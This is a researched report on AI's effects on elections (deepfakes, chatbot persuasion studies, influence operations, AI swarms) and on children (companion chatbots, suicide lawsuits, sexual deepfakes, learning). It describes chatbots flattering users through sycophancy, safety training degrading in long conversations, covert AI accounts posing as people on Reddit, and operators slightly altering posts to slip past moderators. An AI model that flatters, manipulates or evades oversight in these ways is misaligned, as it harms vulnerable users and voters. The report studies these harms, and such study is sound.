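AI lowers the cost of producing disinformation more than its other costs. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. But a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message for a modest fee.

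AI helps less with distributing disinformation. People who make fakes but have no audience still have to buy advertising, win followers or fool an editor. But AI does help posts get past moderators. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, points out in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that people can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get through.

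Voters' exposure to disinformation depends on their attention, which AI doesn't increase. A new fake competes with everything else on their screens, and committed partisans consume most of the falsehoods. But people now ask AI systems about elections. In a survey that Xinhua cites, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. Groups on the left and right have started studying how to influence the answers AI systems give.

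AI can make fakes more realistic, but people readily believe crude fakes that fit what they already think. Someone who believes a vicious story about a candidate was usually going to vote against that candidate anyway. Discouraging people from voting, as the fake Biden call tried to do, doesn't require changing their opinion of any candidate.

Suppose a fake reaches a million voters, a tenth of them are undecided, a tenth of those believe it, and a twentieth of the believers switch their vote. The fake then changes 500 votes (1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05). These rates are invented, but the fake's effect doesn't depend on what it cost to make. If AI cuts that cost from $300 to $1, the fake still changes 500 votes. Making 300 fakes for the old price changes more votes only if each reaches its own audience. Even so, 500 votes are sometimes enough to decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush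 won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

Expectations before the 2024 elections were grim. The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb". The computer scientist Hany Farid made a more careful prediction, though one that any result would have struggled to refute. In Farid and McIsaac (2024), *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, he argued that AI-generated misinformation would definitely affect the US election but that nobody knew how much.

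Researchers have found much less AI disinformation in elections than people feared. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections between January 2023 and the spring of 2024, TechInformed reports. Its researchers then confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 during the European elections, Carter reports in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. The institute told the British parliament that the impact was low mainly because AI produced much less misleading content than politicians and influencers did, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already. The institute's final report found no measurable effect on the US result either, but DIGIT notes the institute's concern that AI-generated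 threats, and the hype around them, were eroding trust.

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in elections that the magazine WIRED had collected worldwide in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. They estimated that the content in each of the other 39 cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or mislabelled footage, outnumbered AI-generated content seven to one in the US election. According to PolitiFact, AI did not drive either of the two big falsehoods of the campaign's final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's hurricane relief.

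Two cases from the following year show the difference between making a realistic fake and distributing content effectively. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a realistic fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly denounced it and won with about 63% of the vote. Romania had to repeat its presidential election in May 2025 because its constitutional court had annulled the first round the previous December, after intelligence files described a coordinated TikTok campaign for a little-known nationalist, Călin Georgescu. The files mainly covered networks of accounts and paid influencers, not deepfakes.

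Campaigns used AI on a much larger scale in the US midterms of November 2026. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. By October the project had found 220 such ads and more than $137 million in spending on them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. It finds these ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring, so it misses some.

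*More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that Republican campaigns placed the vast majority of these ads, usually showing Democratic opponents in invented scenes. In one, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughs at cards reading "Death to America". PolitiFact describes another in which a lifelike AI version of James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist". Republicans were also targets, and much of the content carried no notice that AI had made it.

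The argument that distribution is the bottleneck doesn't fully account for these ads. It holds for a troll with no audience, but a party would buy airtime anyway and can now fill it with scenes that never happened. No one knows how many votes the ads changed. The $137 million measures distribution, and it includes ads that used AI harmlessly.

### Russian and Iranian campaigns

OpenAI can observe some foreign influence campaigns because the people running them use ChatGPT. In October 2026, it described two that it had shut down, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*.

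Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a sham research organisation in Latin America. They recruited local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing who they worked for. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of their work seemed aimed at domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

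Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed a Russian campaign in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. OpenAI had never disrupted an operation at that level. However, the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superior.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, the part of the work that AI makes easiest, but these attracted few likes, views or replies. The articles did better because editors at outlets with real audiences accepted them.

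Most earlier campaigns did worse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation with an AI newsreader whose core account on X had 172 followers. In June 2026 OpenAI found no meaningful spread from a Chinese-linked campaign against American data centres. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes another front, which praised Russia but drew few views for most of its posts.

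OpenAI sees only the operators who use its models and get caught, so more skilful ones may be missing from this record. The company wrote that the two it caught in 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

### The sceptics and their critics

The sceptics think anyone should have expected this record. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that demand drives misinformation. People look for content that fits their worldview, and there is already plenty of it, so new content competes for the same audience. People who don't share that worldview are extremely hard to convince of a falsehood, however well made it is. Kapoor and Narayanan add that people raised the same alarm when OpenAI built the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023. A 1912 US bill would even have made it a crime to retouch photographs without the subject's consent.

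Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make this case most fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*. They also think the alarm is itself harmful because it can divert attention from other harms, lead to poor policy and reduce people's trust in democracy. *Nature* similarly complained that talk of extinction was a distraction, but here the supposed distraction is concern about one of the standard near-term harms.

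Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* accepts that the worst predictions for 2024 did not come true, but argues that it is just as rash to conclude that AI had little effect on that year's elections, because there is too little data to know either way. Lists of known deepfakes depend on someone noticing and reporting them, which is less likely in private messages than on a public feed. The lists also don't show who saw the deepfakes or what those people did next.

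The sceptics are probably right about the deepfakes of 2024. Their argument is weaker for chatbots, which can ask what a voter thinks and answer each objection without needing a fake.

### Persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, is the largest study of AI political persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average and lasted about nine minutes. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9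 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, never added more than one point. But more claims also meant more errors. Overall, 19% of the claims were inaccurate, rising to about 30% in the most persuasive conditions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product. The study therefore mostly measured persuasion, with some misinformation mixed in.

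For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

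Effects were larger in the experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points after a conversation with the model that supported him, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told the model to avoid facts. Across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

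Later studies confirm that chatbots persuade people, but findings differ on whether using information or interacting makes them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Telling the models to use information made some of them more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less so, so the earlier finding about facts may not apply to all models. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did not find interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one, although the much larger study in Science did.

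In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and human experts in 18,978 conversations. The AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. This suggests that opponents can be persuaded, at least on policy questions. The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

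### Why these effects do not carry over to a campaign

The experiments paid people to take part, but real voters can close the window, and getting them to listen is the hardest part of campaigning. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They heard no reply from the other side, whereas in a campaign both sides can use a chatbot.

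Lin and colleagues found that chatting with an AI shifted vote choice by roughly 3 points in the United States. If a campaign invites a million voters to chat and 1% accept, an effect of that size moves 300 votes. The effect also fades. About a third of the shift in candidate preference remained a month later in the American experiment, and if the effect on votes fades at the same rate, the 300 become 100. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

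Stated opinions are also a poor guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, large effects for a seven-minute chat. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign might therefore gain more by using a chatbot to mobilise its supporters than to convert opponents, although signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

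Field experiments, which follow actual voters, usually find much smaller effects than surveys do. Aggarwal et al. (2023) followed an $8.9 million advertising programme aimed at 2 million American voters for eight months in 2020. The programme had no detectable effect on average turnout, but turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among voters leaning towards Biden and fell by about 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump. Chen, Kalla and others estimated in 2025 that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning, though ordinary methods were much easier to scale up.

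Reaching people would be easier if the persuasion came from an assistant they already consult. A company that tilted its chatbot's answers, or an outsider who gained control of the model, would not have to recruit anyone to talk to it. The experiments are better evidence about this danger than about campaign bots, and counting viral deepfakes would not detect this kind of persuasion.

### The liar's dividend and AI swarms

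AI can also damage an election even if nobody believes a fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage deepfakes give to people caught doing something wrong, who can dismiss real evidence as fake. A politician who has done nothing wrong can use the same doubt to deny an unwelcome fact. In August 2024, Trump claimed that AI had generated a photograph of a large crowd greeting Harris at an airport in Detroit. Thousands of people had been there, and several news organisations had filmed them.

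Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a true scandal misinformation kept more support than those who did not respond, but only when people had read about the scandal. The false claim mostly failed when people had seen the scandal on video. The researchers collected their data before realistic AI video became common, so video evidence may be less effective against such denials now. Warnings about deepfakes could also make the denials more believable. If people can no longer agree on basic facts, the danger could be far greater in an emergency than in a campaign.

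A swarm is a large group of AI-run accounts that coordinate, keep up separate personalities and adapt to replies. Older bots were easy to spot because they repeated the same message. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that swarms could create the false appearance of a consensus. People often judge what is normal or acceptable by what others seem to think, so a fake consensus can influence them even if every post is an opinion that contains no false claim.

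There is some evidence that such accounts can pass as people. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for four months, posting more than 1,700 comments. The moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them. It is less clear whether swarms can attract attention, since hardly anyone liked or answered the Iranian comments. A successful swarm would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

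### Labels, provenance marks and platform rules

Labelling AI-generated content helps when the harm comes from viewers mistaking an invented scene for a real one, as in the El-Sayed ad. It does little about persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Labels can also backfire. In experiments by Gordon Pennycook and others, putting warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the unmarked ones. Anyone who wants to deceive voters will leave the label off, so a labelling rule mainly binds campaigns and companies that follow it willingly or that a regulator can compel. State laws on election deepfakes have the same limit, and American courts have struck some of them down.

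Provenance marks record where a file came from. Under the Content Credentials standard, a camera or an AI program attaches a signed record to the file, and tampering with the file or the record breaks the signature. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the image, sound or text that software can detect. A screenshot removes the signed record, and the makers of a fake can choose a model that adds no watermark. Viewers also benefit from these marks only if platforms display what they find. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers it wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this.

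Provenance is more promising for proving that real footage is real. A news agency that signs its pictures can rebut a politician who calls them fake. However, a missing signature does not prove that an image is fake, because most genuine photographs and phone videos are still unsigned.

When AI-generated content isn't marked, voters have to guess whether it is real or ask a chatbot. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Some were also still willing to create fake election images. Stricter rules at the big AI companies would stop casual users more than determined ones. Hackenburg,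 Tappin and colleagues showed that extra training could make an open model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

Platforms control distribution, the step where AI helps a faker least. Public Knowledge's *So Far, the Biggest Threat to Election Integrity in 2024 Isn't Deepfakes* (2024) blamed weak content moderation more than AI. A platform can enforce a rule against networks of fake accounts without deciding whether a political claim is true, and the rule would apply equally to the Romanian TikTok campaign and to an AI swarm. However, outsiders cannot check the enforcement without data. Stockwell, who led the Alan Turing Institute's election research, calls in *Lessons Learned* (2025) for platforms to give researchers access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns. The data could also show how many people saw a fake, which the lists of known cases leave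 out.

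## Harms to children

When politicians promise to protect children from AI, they may have any of four harms in mind. Children can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or turn to one when distressed and get a dangerous reply. Someone can use AI to make sexual images of a child. Pupils can let AI do their schoolwork and learn less. A chatbot can show children content unsuitable for their age. A measure against one of these harms may do nothing about the others. For example, an age check on a companion app doesn't stop a teenager from making fake nudes of a classmate.

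Individual cases of harm to children often leave better evidence than job losses or election fakes do, because chatbots keep transcripts and an abusive image is itself proof that someone made it. Researchers mostly don't know what share of the children who use AI suffer each harm.

### Emotional dependence and unsafe replies

A companion chatbot is an AI service designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. On Character.AI, the most popular one among American teenagers, users talk to characters that they or other users have invented. Many children also use general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions.

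Companies train these systems partly on raters' or users' judgements of replies, which makes the model more likely to produce the kind they liked. People tend to like agreement, so the model comes to agree too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users excessively. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. A companion app also tends to earn more from users who keep coming back, so its maker has a reason to favour replies that prolong the conversation.

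With most users, an agreeable chatbot only flatters. But when a lonely 14-year-old writes that nobody at home cares about her, an agreeable reply reinforces that belief. A reply that questioned the thought, or told her to stop chatting and find an adult, would be better for her, but she might rate it lower and stop using the chatbot.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. A language model writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far. A first message about suicide closely resembles the examples in safety training and usually produces a helpline number. After hundreds of messages, the model is also continuing a long pattern of intimacy and agreement, which can outweigh that training. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company's admission in August 2025 that in long exchanges "parts of the model's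 safety training may degrade". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can also look harmless on its own when the warning signs are in an earlier, separate chat.

Surveys give different figures for how many children confide in AI, mostly because their questions differ. The highest figure comes from *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the group defined companions as digital friends or characters and included tools like ChatGPT. Michael Robb, the group's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, although the questionnaire was meant to prevent that.

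Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked a narrower question and found that 12% of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, of whom 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 37% of those who used AI, or about 32% of all the children, had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. These surveys suggest that roughly an eighth to a third of young Americans have talked to a chatbot about personal troubles.

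Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 92% of the young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots in McBain and colleagues' survey found it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warned that this may partly reflect flattery (HealthDay, 2026). There is better evidence of benefit for chatbots that deliver a structured course of therapy. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats the evidence that chatbots reduce symptoms in the short term as relatively strong only for these systems. It rates the evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness as emerging or preliminary.

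Experiments show that a chatbot's style affects how attached teenagers feel to it. In *I am here for you* (2025), about 280 adolescents compared a chatbot that talked like a caring friend with one that was open about being a machine. They felt closer to the friendly one (rated 3.62 against 2.83) and trusted it slightly more, but found both about equally helpful. The friendly style appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. However, these were reactions to a style, and feeling close to a chatbot is not in itself a harm.

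### Do chatbots cause distress or attract it?

Children who use AI a lot are lonelier. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media suggests that lonely children may seek support from AI, or that too much AI may displace healthier ways of coping. Both could be true of the same child. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* reviewed studies linking chatbot use to loneliness, depression and social anxiety, and repeatedly found that studies that question people only once cannot establish whether the distress came before the chatbot use.

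For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who continued reported lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for their initial well-being. Less time with other people in person explained most of the link.

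But the effect was tiny. Users whose chatbot use was higher at the start by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through continued use. Nearly two-thirds of the participants dropped out. Because Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, people who became unhappy during the year may have withdrawn from friends and talked to the chatbot more as a result. The study covered the platform's users in general, not children in particular.

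Averages can also hide a severe effect on a few people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and found accounts of emotional support turning into attachment, and of attachment disrupting schoolwork and social life. People who post about these problems aren't typical users, so their accounts cannot show how common the problems are. Similarly, according to the review of human-like agents, researchers have documented the harms of dependence and displacement in some groups but have not measured a causal effect across the population.

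OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This is one of the few figures that cover a whole service, but it includes users of all ages and doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Some may have received help they would not have sought elsewhere. To estimate harm per user, researchers would need to know how the replies affected these people and what would have happened without the chatbot.

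Unsafe replies are easier to establish because a tester can pose as a teenager in a crisis and read the responses. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites such tests, which found inconsistent safeguards, particularly in companion products. These tests show that a product is defective, but not how often real children encounter the defect. Knowing that the defect exists may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to require a repair.

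### The lawsuits and the end of Character.AI

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot playing a fictional character, that it had drawn him into sexualised conversations, and that the company had released a dangerous product to children without adequate safeguards. She also sued Google, which had rehired the company's founders and licensed its technology. The defendants denied responsibility.

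The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the American constitution protects a chatbot's words as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and she allowed claims that the app was a defective product. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the death. In January 2026 the parties, along with several other families, agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no court will decide that question in this case.

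Raine v. OpenAI concerns a general assistant rather than a companion app. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California court in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. They allege that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and kept talking with him despite clear signs of danger. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count would include messages urging him to get help, so the content of the messages matters more than their number. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

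If both sides are right about the record, ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger, but the conversation continued. That would fit OpenAI's own account of how safeguards fail. More families have since sued. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are also allegations, and a court would still have to find that the product's design caused the harm.

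In November 2025, before any trial, Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, as Robb recounts in a presentation on AI companions. On October 12, 2026, it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself, and it pauses most lawsuits against the company. The timing doesn't establish that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, since the company also had to pay for running its models and had given up its youngest customers.

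In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company announced on December 2 that a firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), $24.7 million of the bid for the platform is cash, and the sale includes 21 million user accounts. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

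People told Character.ai's chatbots things they would tell no one else, and those conversations are part of the sale. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract. The company answers that the buyer will run the service rather than trade in data, and that no accounts of users under 18, or their data, will change hands. But it can keep that promise only for users it knows are under 18. If a 15-year-old signed up as an adult and the company never found out, her chats would go to the buyer too.

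### AI-made sexual images

Image generators can produce sexual pictures of children who don't exist, and "nudification" tools turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed child into a fake nude. An abuser now needs only a picture of the child, not access to the child, and the picture may come from a school website or a friend's phone. A real child can be humiliated or blackmailed even if nobody believes the image is genuine. Images of invented children have no such victim, but they add to the supply of abuse material, and police may waste time trying to find the child shown.

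The largest estimate comes from a study in 11 countries by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, with the police organisation Interpol and the campaign network ECPAT. UNICEF (2026) reported that at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year. In some of the countries the rate was about one child in 25, according to AFP's *UNICEF warns of rise in sexual deepfakes of children* (2026). The total is extrapolated from household surveys, so it leaves out children who didn't know about the images or were unwilling to tell an interviewer.

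The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and has it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up 14% on the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,440, and nearly two-thirds of them were in the most extreme category under British law, as The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports. If the two counts are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third. Makers of this material were probably moving to video as the tools improved, though a change in where analysts looked could also explain the shift.

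These AI-made files are a small share of the abuse material that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) finds. It handled 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse material of all kinds in 2025, and even if each report contained a single image, AI-made files would be less than 3% of the total. The counts may be too low, though, because IWF analysts don't see what pupils send each other in private chats and may mistake more AI images for photographs as the images become more realistic. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* also warns that its figures don't necessarily represent separate individuals, because some creators make large sets of images of the same child.

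Reports from children give a closer estimate of the number of victims. A British helpline that the IWF runs with the charity Childline received 420 reports of suspected faked images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software. ESCB, an English child-protection board, adds that 268 confirmed cases of abuse material involved suspected fakes by the end of June. Better awareness of the helpline could explain some of the increase, but the IWF's analysts also found more AI images in those six months than in all of 2025.

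This harm has the clearest cause of the four, because the image plainly comes before the child's distress. It has no offsetting benefit for children, but its scale is still uncertain.

### Schoolwork

Chatbots could harm children's learning by removing the effort it requires. A pupil who struggles with an equation practises the steps she will need in the exam, but she misses that practice if she copies a chatbot's answer. A chatbot could also help her learn by removing useless effort, such as an hour spent stuck on a misprint.

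*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal PNAS in 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only books and notes, with a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a tutoring version of the same chatbot. The tutoring version had the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

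During practice, pupils using the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those using only books, and pupils using the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group (about 0.27 instead of 0.32 out of 1), or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The tutor group did about as well as the book group, so the tutor's safeguards removed nearly all the harm, but the big gains during practice produced no extra learning.

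The plain chatbot gave the correct answer only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the main problem was pupils using it as a crutch. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which makes copying from them more rewarding, but pupils who copy still miss the practice.

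Some evidence from outside experiments shows the same pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), by Sina Rismanchian and researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill, uses millions of records from the online mathematics platform ALEKS to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which they can't easily give to one. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, high-school students spent 31% less time on word problems than before, and middle-school students spent 9% less. Ten- and eleven-year-olds showed no change.

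The data on learning come from older students taking college placement tests. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the share of word problems that students answered correctly under supervision after practising fell from about 80% to about 60%, while performance on graphing problems held up. A general decline in mathematics after the pandemic would have lowered both. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone was using AI, but it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only the problems a chatbot can easily solve and only since early 2023.

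Other studies from 2026 find benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. A week later, the AI group scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on a test without help, a gain about as large as the loss in Turkey. The advantage lasted for students who had used AI to explain things but faded for those who had it write the essay. However, students chose how to use AI, so those who sought explanations may have differed from the start from those who had it write the essay. The participants were also adults at a selective college who worked under supervision and knew that a test would follow, unlike a 14-year-old doing homework at home.

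*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 770 high-school students in Taipei over a five-month programming course. All of them had an AI tutor that withheld answers until they had made an effort. For half of them, software also chose each practice problem to suit the student's progress, and that half scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in a final exam taken without AI. The result shows that better design improves an AI tutor, but because every student had one, it doesn't show whether having a tutor is better than having none. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a smaller trial in five British secondary schools, compared a Google tutoring model with human tutors. Pupils who had the model's support solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those with human tutors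 alone. Google and the platform that hosted the trial ran it themselves.

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Pupils learn less when AI gives them answers, but can learn as much or more when it makes them think. Most evidence of benefit is short-term, though. Chung and colleagues point out that about 70% of the studies behind one positive review lasted eight weeks or less. Children also choose their own tools at home, where an ordinary chatbot is free and finishes the homework faster.

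### Unsuitable content

General chatbots learn from text written mostly by and for adults, and they usually serve adults and children through the same product. Filters classify each reply by its likely meaning, and they sometimes block harmless replies or allow harmful ones. Role-play makes classification harder because a violent or sexual scene can develop gradually within a story. A child may also get bad advice about dieting or drugs in a polite reply.

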